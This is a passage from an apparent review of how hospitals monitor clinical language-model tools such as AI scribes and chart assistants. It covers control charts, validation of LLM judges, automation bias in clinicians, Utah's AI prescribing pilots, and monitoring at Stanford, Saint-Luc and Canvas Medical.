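| Translation | Translating written information; interpreting in clinic |
| Information retrieval | Literature searches; finding documents in a chart |
| Safety guardrails | Detecting hallucinations; LLM judges |

For each family, hospitals would track some of nine dimensions: accuracy, reasoning, style, refusals and sycophancy, robustness to varied inputs, equity, user preference, toxic language, and process measures such as cost and delay. Reasoning is a priority only for decision support and retrieval, which looks too narrow because summarizing also requires judging which facts matter.

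Kellogg and colleagues describe an imagined hospital that uses a model for summaries of hospital stays, ambient documentation and discharge instructions. Staff occasionally flag missing information in all three, but too rarely for any one task to stand out. When the hospital groups the flags, it finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it adds a step that shortens long inputs. In a second scenario, a rare word fragment repeated many times in one patient's notes triggers biased language. Simulations show that the other summary tasks have the same fault, and a single input filter is enough to protect all of them.

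The grouping is also uncertain, because discharge instructions count as summarisation in this example but as simplification in the list of families. Kellogg and colleagues accept that a task can use several capabilities, so each hospital has to decide how to group its flags.

They also acknowledge that their lists of capabilities and metrics are incomplete, and that nobody has settled how often to test or what result should trigger action. Staff can't review every metric by hand, and automated measures, including LLM judges, need validation too. Hospitals have little insight into vendors' models, and a fix that works for one task may fail for another. Very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations without human review, still need individual monitoring, and every product needs its own evaluation before use.

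### Whether one task's results inform another's

Kellogg and colleagues offer no data for their central claim, but comparisons between models provide some indirect evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on others.

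Much of this pattern reflects the gap between strong and weak models, which provides little information about changes in the one model a hospital uses. Across the 45 models in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after the researchers removed the effect of each model's general ability. Tasks in the same capability family still had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for tasks in different families. This gives some support to grouping tasks by family, although a correlation of 0.38 means that two tasks share only about 14% of their remaining variation.

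Task labels can also mislead. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) warns that tasks that appear to belong together can depend on different skills. In *CardioBench* (2026), the best model overall ranked first in only six of the 13 cardiology tasks.

These comparisons are all between models at a single point in time. Monitoring depends on whether performance on different tasks falls together when one model changes, which is probably determined by where the fault starts. A new model version that ignores the end of long inputs could damage every summary task, while a bad edit to the scribe's prompt would damage only the scribe. Prompts and workflow made a large difference to errors in the summarisation experiments by Asgari and colleagues. Pooling results across tasks also makes no sense if the tasks run on different models, and a hospital that buys from several vendors may not know whether they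 do.

### A pooling example

Suppose three summary tasks each average 10 flagged errors a month, and in one month all three produce 15. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of a count when events occur independently at a known average rate. For an average of 10, the chance of 15 or more is about 8%. With three tasks, at least one will reach 15 by chance in almost one month in four, so a count of 15 on one task alone is not unusual.

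Together the tasks produced 45 errors when 30 were expected. If the expected error rate still held, the chance of 45 or more would be only about 0.6%, so the pooled count is good evidence of a problem that the separate counts could not establish.

Suppose the tasks produce 20, 8 and 7. If nothing were wrong, the chance of 20 or more in the first task would be about 0.3%, so something probably is wrong with it. But the chance of a total of 35 or more would be about 20%, so someone who saw only the total would miss the fault. A fault in a small task can be even harder to see when its count is pooled with a busy task's, because the busy task's ordinary monthly variation may exceed the small task's entire count.

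The calculation also assumes that the flags are independent, which they are not if one patient's long chart produces errors in two tasks. If all flags came in such pairs, the chance of a total around 45 would rise from 0.6% to between 3% and 5%. Training that made staff more alert to errors would also raise all three counts without any change in the model.

### Control charts, false alarms and delay

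A control chart makes this comparison routine. Staff set a limit in advance, plot each month's count against the expected value, and investigate any count that reaches the limit.

A lower alarm limit detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms. For one task that normally has 10 errors a month, a limit of 15 gives a false alarm about once a year and detects a lasting rise to 15 errors a month in about two months on average. A limit of 20 gives a false alarm about once in 24 years but takes eight months on average to detect the same rise.

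To test pooling fairly, the table compares one pooled chart with three separate charts, using limits that produce false alarms about equally often.

| Average time | One pooled chart, limit 44 | Three separate charts, limit 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| Between false alarms | 103 months | 97 months |
| To detect a rise from 10 to 15 in every task | 1.7 months | 3.0 months |
| To detect a rise from 10 to 20 in one task | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |

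Pooling detects a shared fault about five or six weeks sooner, but takes about seven weeks longer to detect one that is not shared. A hospital can run both pooled and task charts, with slightly higher limits to keep false alarms down. This supports using capability-based monitoring in addition to monitoring by task, rather than as a replacement.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, sustained rises. Each month, staff subtract an allowance from the count and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero if it becomes negative. With an allowance of 12.5, monthly counts of 15, 14, 16 and 15 bring the total to 2.5, 4, 7.5 and 10. A limit of 8 would trigger an alarm in the fourth month, although no monthly count came near 20.

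Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart in Bern to track the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women. The chart briefly rose above its warning limit (0.231 against a limit of 0.225) and then fell back. They attributed this to small numbers of patients in some periods. They had also estimated normal variation from only two 18-day periods, which is very little data for setting a limit.

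Someone has to choose in advance what all of these charts count, so they can miss an unexpected change after an update. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to look for. Before each new note arrives, the software places a bet on how recent notes differ from a reference set, for example that they are shorter. The bets win nothing on average if nothing has changed, but if the notes have changed, the winnings grow until they cross a limit and trigger an alarm.

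A limit of 1,000 means false alarms should be at least 1,000 notes apart on average, provided the reference set is large enough. In the researchers' tests, 30 notes were enough. Busy hospitals need a higher limit, because at the pace of the Davis study, 1,000 notes would take only about eight days.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on scribe drafts and clinicians' edits from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, from 60 days before and after a known model update. The monitors that learned as they went detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. One version expressed its bets as yes-or-no questions about the notes, which showed that clinicians now spent less effort restructuring drafts and deleting irrelevant text. Many of the rheumatologists reported that the update had improved the notes, which the alarm alone could not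 have established.

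## Reviewing outputs with clinicians and with other models

The error counts for a control chart come from reading notes. Paying clinicians to read every note twice is too expensive, so hospitals and vendors increasingly use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the output of the first. The judge receives the output, a prompt with the grading criteria, and usually the source text. It returns a score, a choice between two texts, or a pass-or-fail grade.

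### Why clinicians should also read notes that passed

Kellogg and colleagues recommend two tiers of review, in which LLM judges screen outputs often and cheaply and people check those the judges flag. A hospital also needs clinicians to read a random sample of the notes that the judges did not flag.

Suppose an AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes, and 267 contain a serious error. The judge flags 80% of the notes with an error (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the notes without one (its specificity).

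| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 213 | 487 | 700 |
| Passed | 54 | 9,246 | 9,300 |
| Total | 267 | 9,733 | 10,000 |

Clinicians who read only the 700 flagged notes would dismiss 487 false alarms, correct 213 errors and miss the other 54. If an update made the judge worse at spotting omissions, the judge would flag fewer notes, and the hospital might conclude that the scribe had improved. Reading a random 300 of the passed notes would give the hospital about an 83% chance of seeing at least one missed error. User complaints are a poor substitute for this sampling, because users tend to give less feedback as they get used to a tool.

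Aidoc, a company that sells imaging AI, describes a version of this arrangement for its software that detects blood clots in the lungs. A language model read the radiologists' reports on 11,999 scans and compared them with the software's findings. The two disagreed on 373 scans, which radiologists then reviewed. Of these, 29 triggered an alert because no radiologist had engaged with the software's positive finding, and four of the 29 showed real additional clots. The radiologist's report is useful because it is a separate reading of the same scan, but a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed would cause no disagreement and so no review. Hospitals that use AI scribes usually have no second note to compare with the scribe's.

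### Estimating the true error rate

The share of notes a judge flags is not the scribe's error rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction for an imperfect judge:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 7% of notes flagged, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.75, or about 2.7%. That figure depends heavily on the specificity.

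| Specificity | Estimated true rate, with 7% flagged and 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 93% | 0% |
| 94% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 2.7% |
| 96% | 3.9% |
| 97% | 5.2% |

A one-point error in specificity changes the estimate by about half its value, because almost all the notes are free of serious errors and so even a small false alarm rate produces many flags. At 93% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative rate, which means one of the inputs is wrong. Changing the sensitivity has much less effect, giving estimates of 3.1% at 70% sensitivity and 2.4% at 90%.

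Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of work. If clinicians confirmed that 500 notes had no serious error and the judge passed 95% of them, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 93.1% to 96.9%. The corresponding error rates run from 0.1% to 5.1%, too wide a range for most decisions. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 such notes, and the hospital would have to repeat the measurement whenever the judge changed.

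Estimating the error rate directly from the reviews is often better. Suppose clinicians read all 700 flagged notes and find 213 serious errors, then read a random 300 of the 9,300 passed notes and find two. Scaling up those two gives an estimate of 62 errors among the passed notes, for a total of 275, or about 2.8%. The plausible range is 2.2% to 4.4%. This method takes 1,000 reviews but requires no assumption about specificity. The formula is more useful for adjusting the judge's monthly figures between such reviews. Both methods assume that clinicians notice every error in the notes they read.

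### How well judges agree with clinicians

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies for which they compared agreement rates, LLM judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most common judge, so many of these results come from old models.

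Agreement rates can make a useless judge look good. If 97% of notes have no serious error, a judge that passes everything agrees with clinicians 97% of the time but misses every serious error. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 perfect agreement. In one study in the review, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

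Judges do best on narrow questions with explicit criteria. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used judges for tasks such as extracting a list of diagnoses from a model's answer. When a clinician checked their work, each judge had found at least 96% of the relevant items, and at least 95% of the items it reported were correct. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.852) in classifying answers to patients' questions about surgery.

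Completeness is harder to judge than accuracy. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which covers answers to eye-care questions, reports a kappa between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist of 0.788 for accuracy but 0.436 for completeness. The ophthalmologist and a junior doctor also agreed less well on completeness, at 0.572, so part of the difficulty is that doctors disagree about what an answer should include. This is a serious weakness for monitoring AI scribes, because Asgari and colleagues found in their experiments that major omissions were more common than major hallucinations.

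Newer models' agreement with clinicians still varies between tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared model judges with physicians on five sets of diagnostic and management cases. On emergency cases, Claude matched the physicians' scores 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. On landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 matched the physicians' scores only 28–30% of the time, and Gemini 68%. No unmodified model matched physicians on all five sets. A hospital therefore has to validate a judge on each task and criterion it plans to use it for, as *AI Consilium* (2026) also recommends. That paper cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

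### The errors judges miss

Agreement figures don't show how many dangerous errors get through. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six models with public weights on German text from University Hospital Essen, using several prompts. For the error-detection test, two oncologists marked errors in 710 sections of letters that a language model had written to explain treatment recommendations to cancer patients.

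The best judge found 90% of the major and critical errors (plausible range 82% to 95%), but it raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement with the oncologists was the lowest of any configuration. The worst judge found 13%, although it was the only model in the group with extra medical training.

Small changes to the model or prompt had large effects on error detection. A version of the best judge that reasons before answering found 62% of the errors with the same prompt. Adding example judgments to the basic prompt raised one model's detection rate by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8. Changing a judge's prompt can therefore do as much damage as changing a scribe's, and the hospital needs to validate the judge again afterwards.

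When judges scored summaries instead of looking for errors, the selected judge chose a different category from the experts 57.2% of the time. It tended to rate accuracy too high and thoroughness too low. The six judges' scores also differed most from the experts' on items where the experts all agreed, even though the right score should be clearest there.

Pakull and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can flag outputs for clinicians to review but should not replace clinicians. The texts they used all came from one hospital. They also excluded the strongest commercial models, which might have done better, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. Many hospitals face the same constraint. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, reports that most studies have not tested judges prospectively in live clinical work.

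### Checking a note claim by claim

A judge that scores a whole note can overlook one false sentence. A more careful method splits the note into single claims, searches the record for relevant passages, and has the judge label each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. For example, "She takes apixaban and has no drug allergies" becomes two claims. If the record lists both apixaban and a penicillin allergy, the judge should label the first claim as supported and the second as contradicted.

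Li and colleagues report that this kind of check had 89% agreement with experts across 13,290 claims in summaries of hospital stays. Pakull and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Chung and colleagues of 93.2% agreement with clinicians, higher than the best agreement between two clinicians (88.5%). This is some of the strongest evidence for LLM judges.

The method fits chart summaries better than AI scribes. A summary should contain only what is already in the record, but a visit note should contain new information. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy for the first time, the allergy won't be in the record, so the judge can't distinguish it from an invented one. The judge has to check a scribe's note against the transcript instead, so it will accept any mistake that speech recognition or an interpreter introduced.

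Checking the claims in a note also can't find omissions, because an omitted fact leaves no claim to check. To find them, the hospital has to list the facts that should be present and look for each one in the note. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested this approach with a jury of ten models that voted on whether key facts appeared in clinical summaries. On one set of summaries, the jury's kappa against the majority view of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the jury was probably no worse than a single physician but wasn't shown to be better. Someone also has to decide which facts are important enough to list.

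### When the judge shares the model's blind spots

A judge gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Li and colleagues argue that this is likely when both come from the same model family, because they were probably trained on similar data and have the same gaps. If a scribe's model drops "null" from "null demyelination", reversing the meaning, a judge built on the same model may miss the error and pass the note.

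Using a judge model from another company should help, but perhaps not by much. Pakull and colleagues gave judge models pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by the language model Qwen. When they swapped the order of a pair, every judge was more likely to switch to the machine's summary than to the person's. Some judges from other companies showed this bias more strongly than Qwen did. Experts preferred the human summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge selected for closer study chose it in 66.3%. The models seem to share a bias towards the style of machine-written text.

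Adding more judges has the same limitation. If two judges each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. In the example of 10,000 notes, that would leave 11 serious errors undetected instead of 54. If they always miss the same errors, the second judge adds nothing. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a ten-model jury did much better than its individual members, but Pakull and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a three-model jury. A hospital can check whether its judges miss errors independently by testing them on the same set of known errors and counting how many they all miss.

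### How much a clinician's signature protects patients

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs a draft to catch errors that other checks miss. Planting known errors in drafts is one way to measure how well this works.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, with AI drafts to help. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits.

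The patients were imaginary, so the doctors had no memory of them and could not harm anyone by being careless. Review of a scribe's notes may work better in a real clinic, where a doctor who has just left the consultation can compare the note with memory. But doctors there are also interrupted and have other patients waiting. If review caught only a third of errors, it would reduce a serious error rate of 3% to 2%, which is far less protection than safety teams assume in many hazard logs.

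Experiments with other kinds of AI also show that wrong advice can lead clinicians to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for the most experienced, from 82% to 45%.

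Automation bias may also get harder to avoid as drafts improve. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a note is a different task, but a doctor who has signed 200 accurate drafts has a similar reason to expect no errors in the next one.

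### Ways to improve clinician review

Showing clinicians more information does not necessarily make them more sceptical. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested AI advice on 457 hospital clinicians. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop. Linking each sentence of a note to the matching part of the transcript may be more useful because clinicians can check the sentence directly, but it only helps those who open the links.

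Interfaces can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that did this, for example by having people decide for themselves before seeing the answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. The 199 participants were members of the public making decisions about food, so the size of the effect may differ for clinicians.

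For a diagnostic tool, the software should also keep the clinician's first answer from the model. As the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* indicates, a clinician's view can push the model towards bad advice as well as good. For AI scribes, producing a full second answer would cancel out the time saved, so a reasonable compromise would be to make the doctor confirm allergies, drug doses and the plan separately before signing.

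Hospitals can measure how well these reviews work by having a second clinician compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and count the remaining errors. They can also test reviewers with planted errors, much as airports add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tell the operator about the test. Hospitals should use only simulated patients for such tests, because a planted error that slipped into a real record could harm a patient.

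Training alone looks like a weak defence against errors in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Half saw advice from ChatGPT with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half saw correct advice. The group shown errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The training clearly did not fully protect doctors from the errors, but the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because it included none.

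Kellogg and colleagues also want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI. Clinicians who can no longer do a task themselves will be worse at checking the AI's output and find it harder to cope if the hospital has to switch the tool off.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how much review can be relaxed as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health launched a year-long pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from preapproved topical treatments. It doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe oral drugs.

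Published accounts differ on the details of the review. The table compares ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, with ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | One physician approves each prescription first |
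| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample each week |

The last stage in the ABC News account has two tiers and uses side effects and escalations as flags instead of an LLM judge.

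To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are useful conditions, but 100 patients are too few to establish much about rare harm. By the 3/*n* rule, having no serious events in the first stage rules out only serious event rates above about 3%. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. In the final stage, an error that affects one prescription in 1,000 would appear in a 10% sample about once every 10,000 prescriptions, though a side effect could also bring it to a physician's attention.

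Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate. Physicians in the first stage approve a prescription the AI has already written, so they may accept a choice they wouldn't have made themselves. A stronger test would have them prescribe from the same photographs and answers before seeing the AI's choice.

Unlike the other systems here, the pilot replaces a visit rather than assisting a clinician. From the second stage onwards, a patient can receive a prescription before any physician has looked at the case. Review may then come too late for that patient, although mistakes with acne creams will usually do little harm.

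Utah has left much of the responsibility with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to monitor the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement is not a state endorsement and does not waive any federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

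An earlier Utah pilot suggests that loosening review can take longer than the planned patient counts imply. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. About three months after launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The company had rated the reported disagreements between its system and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most, but the state said it needed more time to draw firm conclusions.

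## How hospitals monitor in practice and respond to incidents

Few hospitals have published results from monitoring a language model in routine use. One of the fullest accounts is *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), which describes Stanford Health Care's ChatEHR system.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford's ChatEHR puts a patient's record into a language model's prompt. Clinicians can ask the model questions in a chat window inside the record software. Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on 9 September 2025, and within about three months it had 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions. Stanford also runs seven automations that each apply a fixed prompt to many records, for example to find patients who might be suitable for hospice care.

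Each automation does one known task, so clinicians can write the correct answers to a set of test cases in advance. Staff rerun these cases whenever a provider updates or retires a model, and use the scores to choose the next model. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' records, because a broken data feed can cause errors even if the model hasn't changed.

In daily use, clinicians mark whether they agree with an automation's output. They agreed with 81% of the hospice flags, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed got a referral to inpatient hospice care. There may be good reasons for the gap, such as patients who prefer to be at home, but it would not have been visible from the agreement rate alone. The agreement rate also excludes suitable patients whom the automation missed, because clinicians respond only to the flags.

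The chat window is harder to monitor because users can ask anything. Stanford sorts the logged questions by task. It also takes a 10% sample of conversations and checks each claim in their summaries against the patient's record. The 719 summaries in the sample averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. A wrong date and a wrong diagnosis count the same in this average, so it doesn't show how many summaries were dangerous.

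Users' ratings were more favourable. About 5% of users rated any answers, and 72.6% of their ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. A summary can be useful and still contain two false statements, so a hospital needs both user ratings and accuracy checks.

Stanford's executives approved the wider release in August 2025, after the team presented its pilot findings. The error rate hardly changed after release from the July pilot's average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. Users are told in the training video to verify answers before relying on them, but the doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed most of the planted errors.

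The pilots did lead to changes. After pilot users asked for improvements, Stanford added records from other hospitals and let users choose the time range. Nurses testing a tool that drafted shift summaries found only one draft in eight usable, and the team concluded that the tool needed significant changes to its prompt and data.

### Fewer complaints at a Belgian hospital

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs a similar assistant on its own server, using Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), a team from the hospital and the Université Catholique de Louvain, reported on its first months of use in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. Clinicians can rate any answer, choose a reason for the rating and add a comment.

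| | One-month pilot | Hospital-wide use, 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Answers rated | 47 of 815 (5.8%) | 190 of about 20,000 (under 1%) |
| Positive and negative ratings | 25 and 22 | 90 and 100 |
| Negative ratings per 1,000 answers | 27 | About 5 |

The last row is calculated from the published counts and assumes one answer to each of the 20,225 user messages. The share of ratings that were negative rose slightly, from 47% to 53%, but a hospital that tracked only complaints would see them fall by more than 80% and might conclude that the assistant had improved. Griot and colleagues think the pilot physicians gave more feedback because they were volunteers and knew that researchers were studying them. Clinicians on a busy ward have little reason to make extra clicks to rate an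 answer that is good enough.

This makes complaints a weak way to find rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 had a serious error, there would have been about 20 such errors in those five months. If clinicians reported 1% of these errors, the hospital would have had only an 18% chance of receiving even one report. At the pilot's feedback rate, the chance would have been 70%. Clinicians probably report serious errors more often than trivial ones, but only if they notice them.

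Ratings can also be misleading. One physician in a pilot rated an answer positively but commented that it had misreported an operation on the patient's eye muscles. A dashboard that only counts ratings would miss this error, so someone has to read the comments.

Complaints can show that a system has a fault, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that it is safe. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. Griot and colleagues suggest adding random samples of conversations and a second model that looks for unsafe answers. Even a modest sample would help. If reviewers had read 190 randomly chosen answers and found no serious errors, they could have ruled out serious error rates above about 1.6%. They can't rule out any rate using the 190 volunteered ratings, because users chose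 which answers to rate.

The hospital did not measure an error rate. To protect patients' anonymity, the researchers classified conversations by their titles and first messages and did not read the answers. A hospital could avoid this problem by having clinicians review answers about patients whose records they can already access.

Saint-Luc hosts the model itself, so no outside provider can suddenly replace it. Staff first test a new model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own tasks. A group of physicians called "champions" then uses it on real cases for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback. The project team sorts incident reports as they arrive and reviews them all at a monthly meeting.

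### Vanderbilt's shared dashboard

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee built VAMOS, a dashboard for monitoring AI tools across the organisation. It tracks measures such as accuracy, fairness and drift in real time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. Other early adopters, including the University of California, San Francisco, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham, are forming a network around the open-source software.

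*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes how a multidisciplinary team worked out what VAMOS's users would need. The paper provides evidence about the design, so a separate study would have to show whether the dashboard finds faults sooner than staff would without it. A dashboard for language models can display an AI scribe's accuracy only if clinicians or LLM judges have checked some of its notes.

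The network may be more valuable than the dashboard. Two hospitals that use the same vendor's scribe could compare error counts after an update, and a simultaneous rise at both would suggest that the problem came from the vendor. Capability-based monitoring would also need a central team, because a single department sees only its own tasks.

### What most hospitals do

The national surveys mostly cover older kinds of AI. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have done these checks.

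*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection. The review also says that "the majority (47.4%)" did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, but 47.4% is not a majority, so its figures need some caution. For imaging, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared AI tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

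Surveys like these probably overstate how much monitoring takes place, because hospitals report on themselves and can truthfully answer yes whether they checked a tool once after launch or sample notes every week. Manufacturers' monitoring often has gaps too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found plans for surveillance after release in only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

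*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two NHS AI deployments. When the tools went live, data governance and procurement were relatively complete, but local validation, staff readiness, monitoring and rules for stopping were less so. Two deployments can't represent the whole NHS, and nobody formally tested whether different raters would give the same scores. The pattern is still plausible, because hospitals usually can't buy software without procurement paperwork but can easily start using it without a stopping rule.

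*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The article doesn't give the review's title, authors or journal, so readers can't check which deployments it covered. Yesil also concludes that monitoring was "entirely absent", but the finding doesn't establish this, because a paper about developing and launching a tool may not describe what happened afterwards. Saint-Luc's monthly incident meetings show that at least one hospital does have formal clinician oversight.

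The published monitoring programmes are probably much better than the average hospital's. Saint-Luc bought a $400,000 server, though other projects also use it, and Saint-Luc estimates that a smaller hospital could run a suitable model on hardware costing under $50,000. Stanford has data scientists and engineers in its IT department. The people who describe these programmes also run them, and a hospital whose monitoring failed has little incentive to write about it. A small hospital that rents an AI scribe may have nobody who can rerun a test set, so it depends heavily on the vendor.

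*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers should now produce practical evidence on how to monitor, including which measurements should trigger action. More surveys would not give hospitals this guidance.

### From a complaint to a tested fix

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a report led to a fix for an error in Hyperscribe, an ambient scribe from the record-software company Canvas Medical. Canvas employees led the research. The lead author is not the Shah who led the ChatEHR paper.

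A clinician reported that a draft note was nearly perfect, except that it attributed the father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The first step after such a report is triage, or deciding how urgent it is. This clinician caught the error, but if another clinician signed a similar note without noticing the error, the false history could affect the patient's later treatment, and any language model that reads the chart could copy it into new notes.

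The next step is to find the cause. Canvas traced the error to vague prompt instructions about recognising speakers. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members. It also switched to another speech recognition provider, whose model was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints about misattribution, which had made up 8 of 107 feedback entries over three months, almost stopped.

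Error reports fell from 78.6% of Hyperscribe's feedback in September to 30.0% in December, though these percentages could come from as few as 14 entries in September and 20 in December. The drop suggests that the team's changes to the prompt and the speech recognition worked, but complaints can also fall because users stop giving feedback, as they did in Brussels. Because the team made both changes together, it isn't clear from the feedback which one helped.

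A better test is to run the new version on cases with known answers. Canvas does this before release, using 823 cases and scoring criteria that took 20 clinicians 919 hours to write and validate. Testing each new version costs about $3,600. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through changes to prompts and output formats, and rose to about 95% only when Canvas moved to newer foundation models.

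An overall score like this may not show whether a fix for a rare error worked. Scripted visits in which patients talk about their relatives' illnesses would be a better test of a fix for the misattribution error. Some scripts should also include clinicians talking about themselves, because reviewers found that Hyperscribe sometimes recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as the patient's history.

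Fixing the software does not correct notes already in the record. The hospital also has to search its logs for other notes drafted by the faulty version, correct them and tell affected patients. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that hospitals and vendors don't always make clear who is responsible for correcting a clinical AI system. The paper proposes that they assign responsibility for investigating incidents, informing patients and providing redress.

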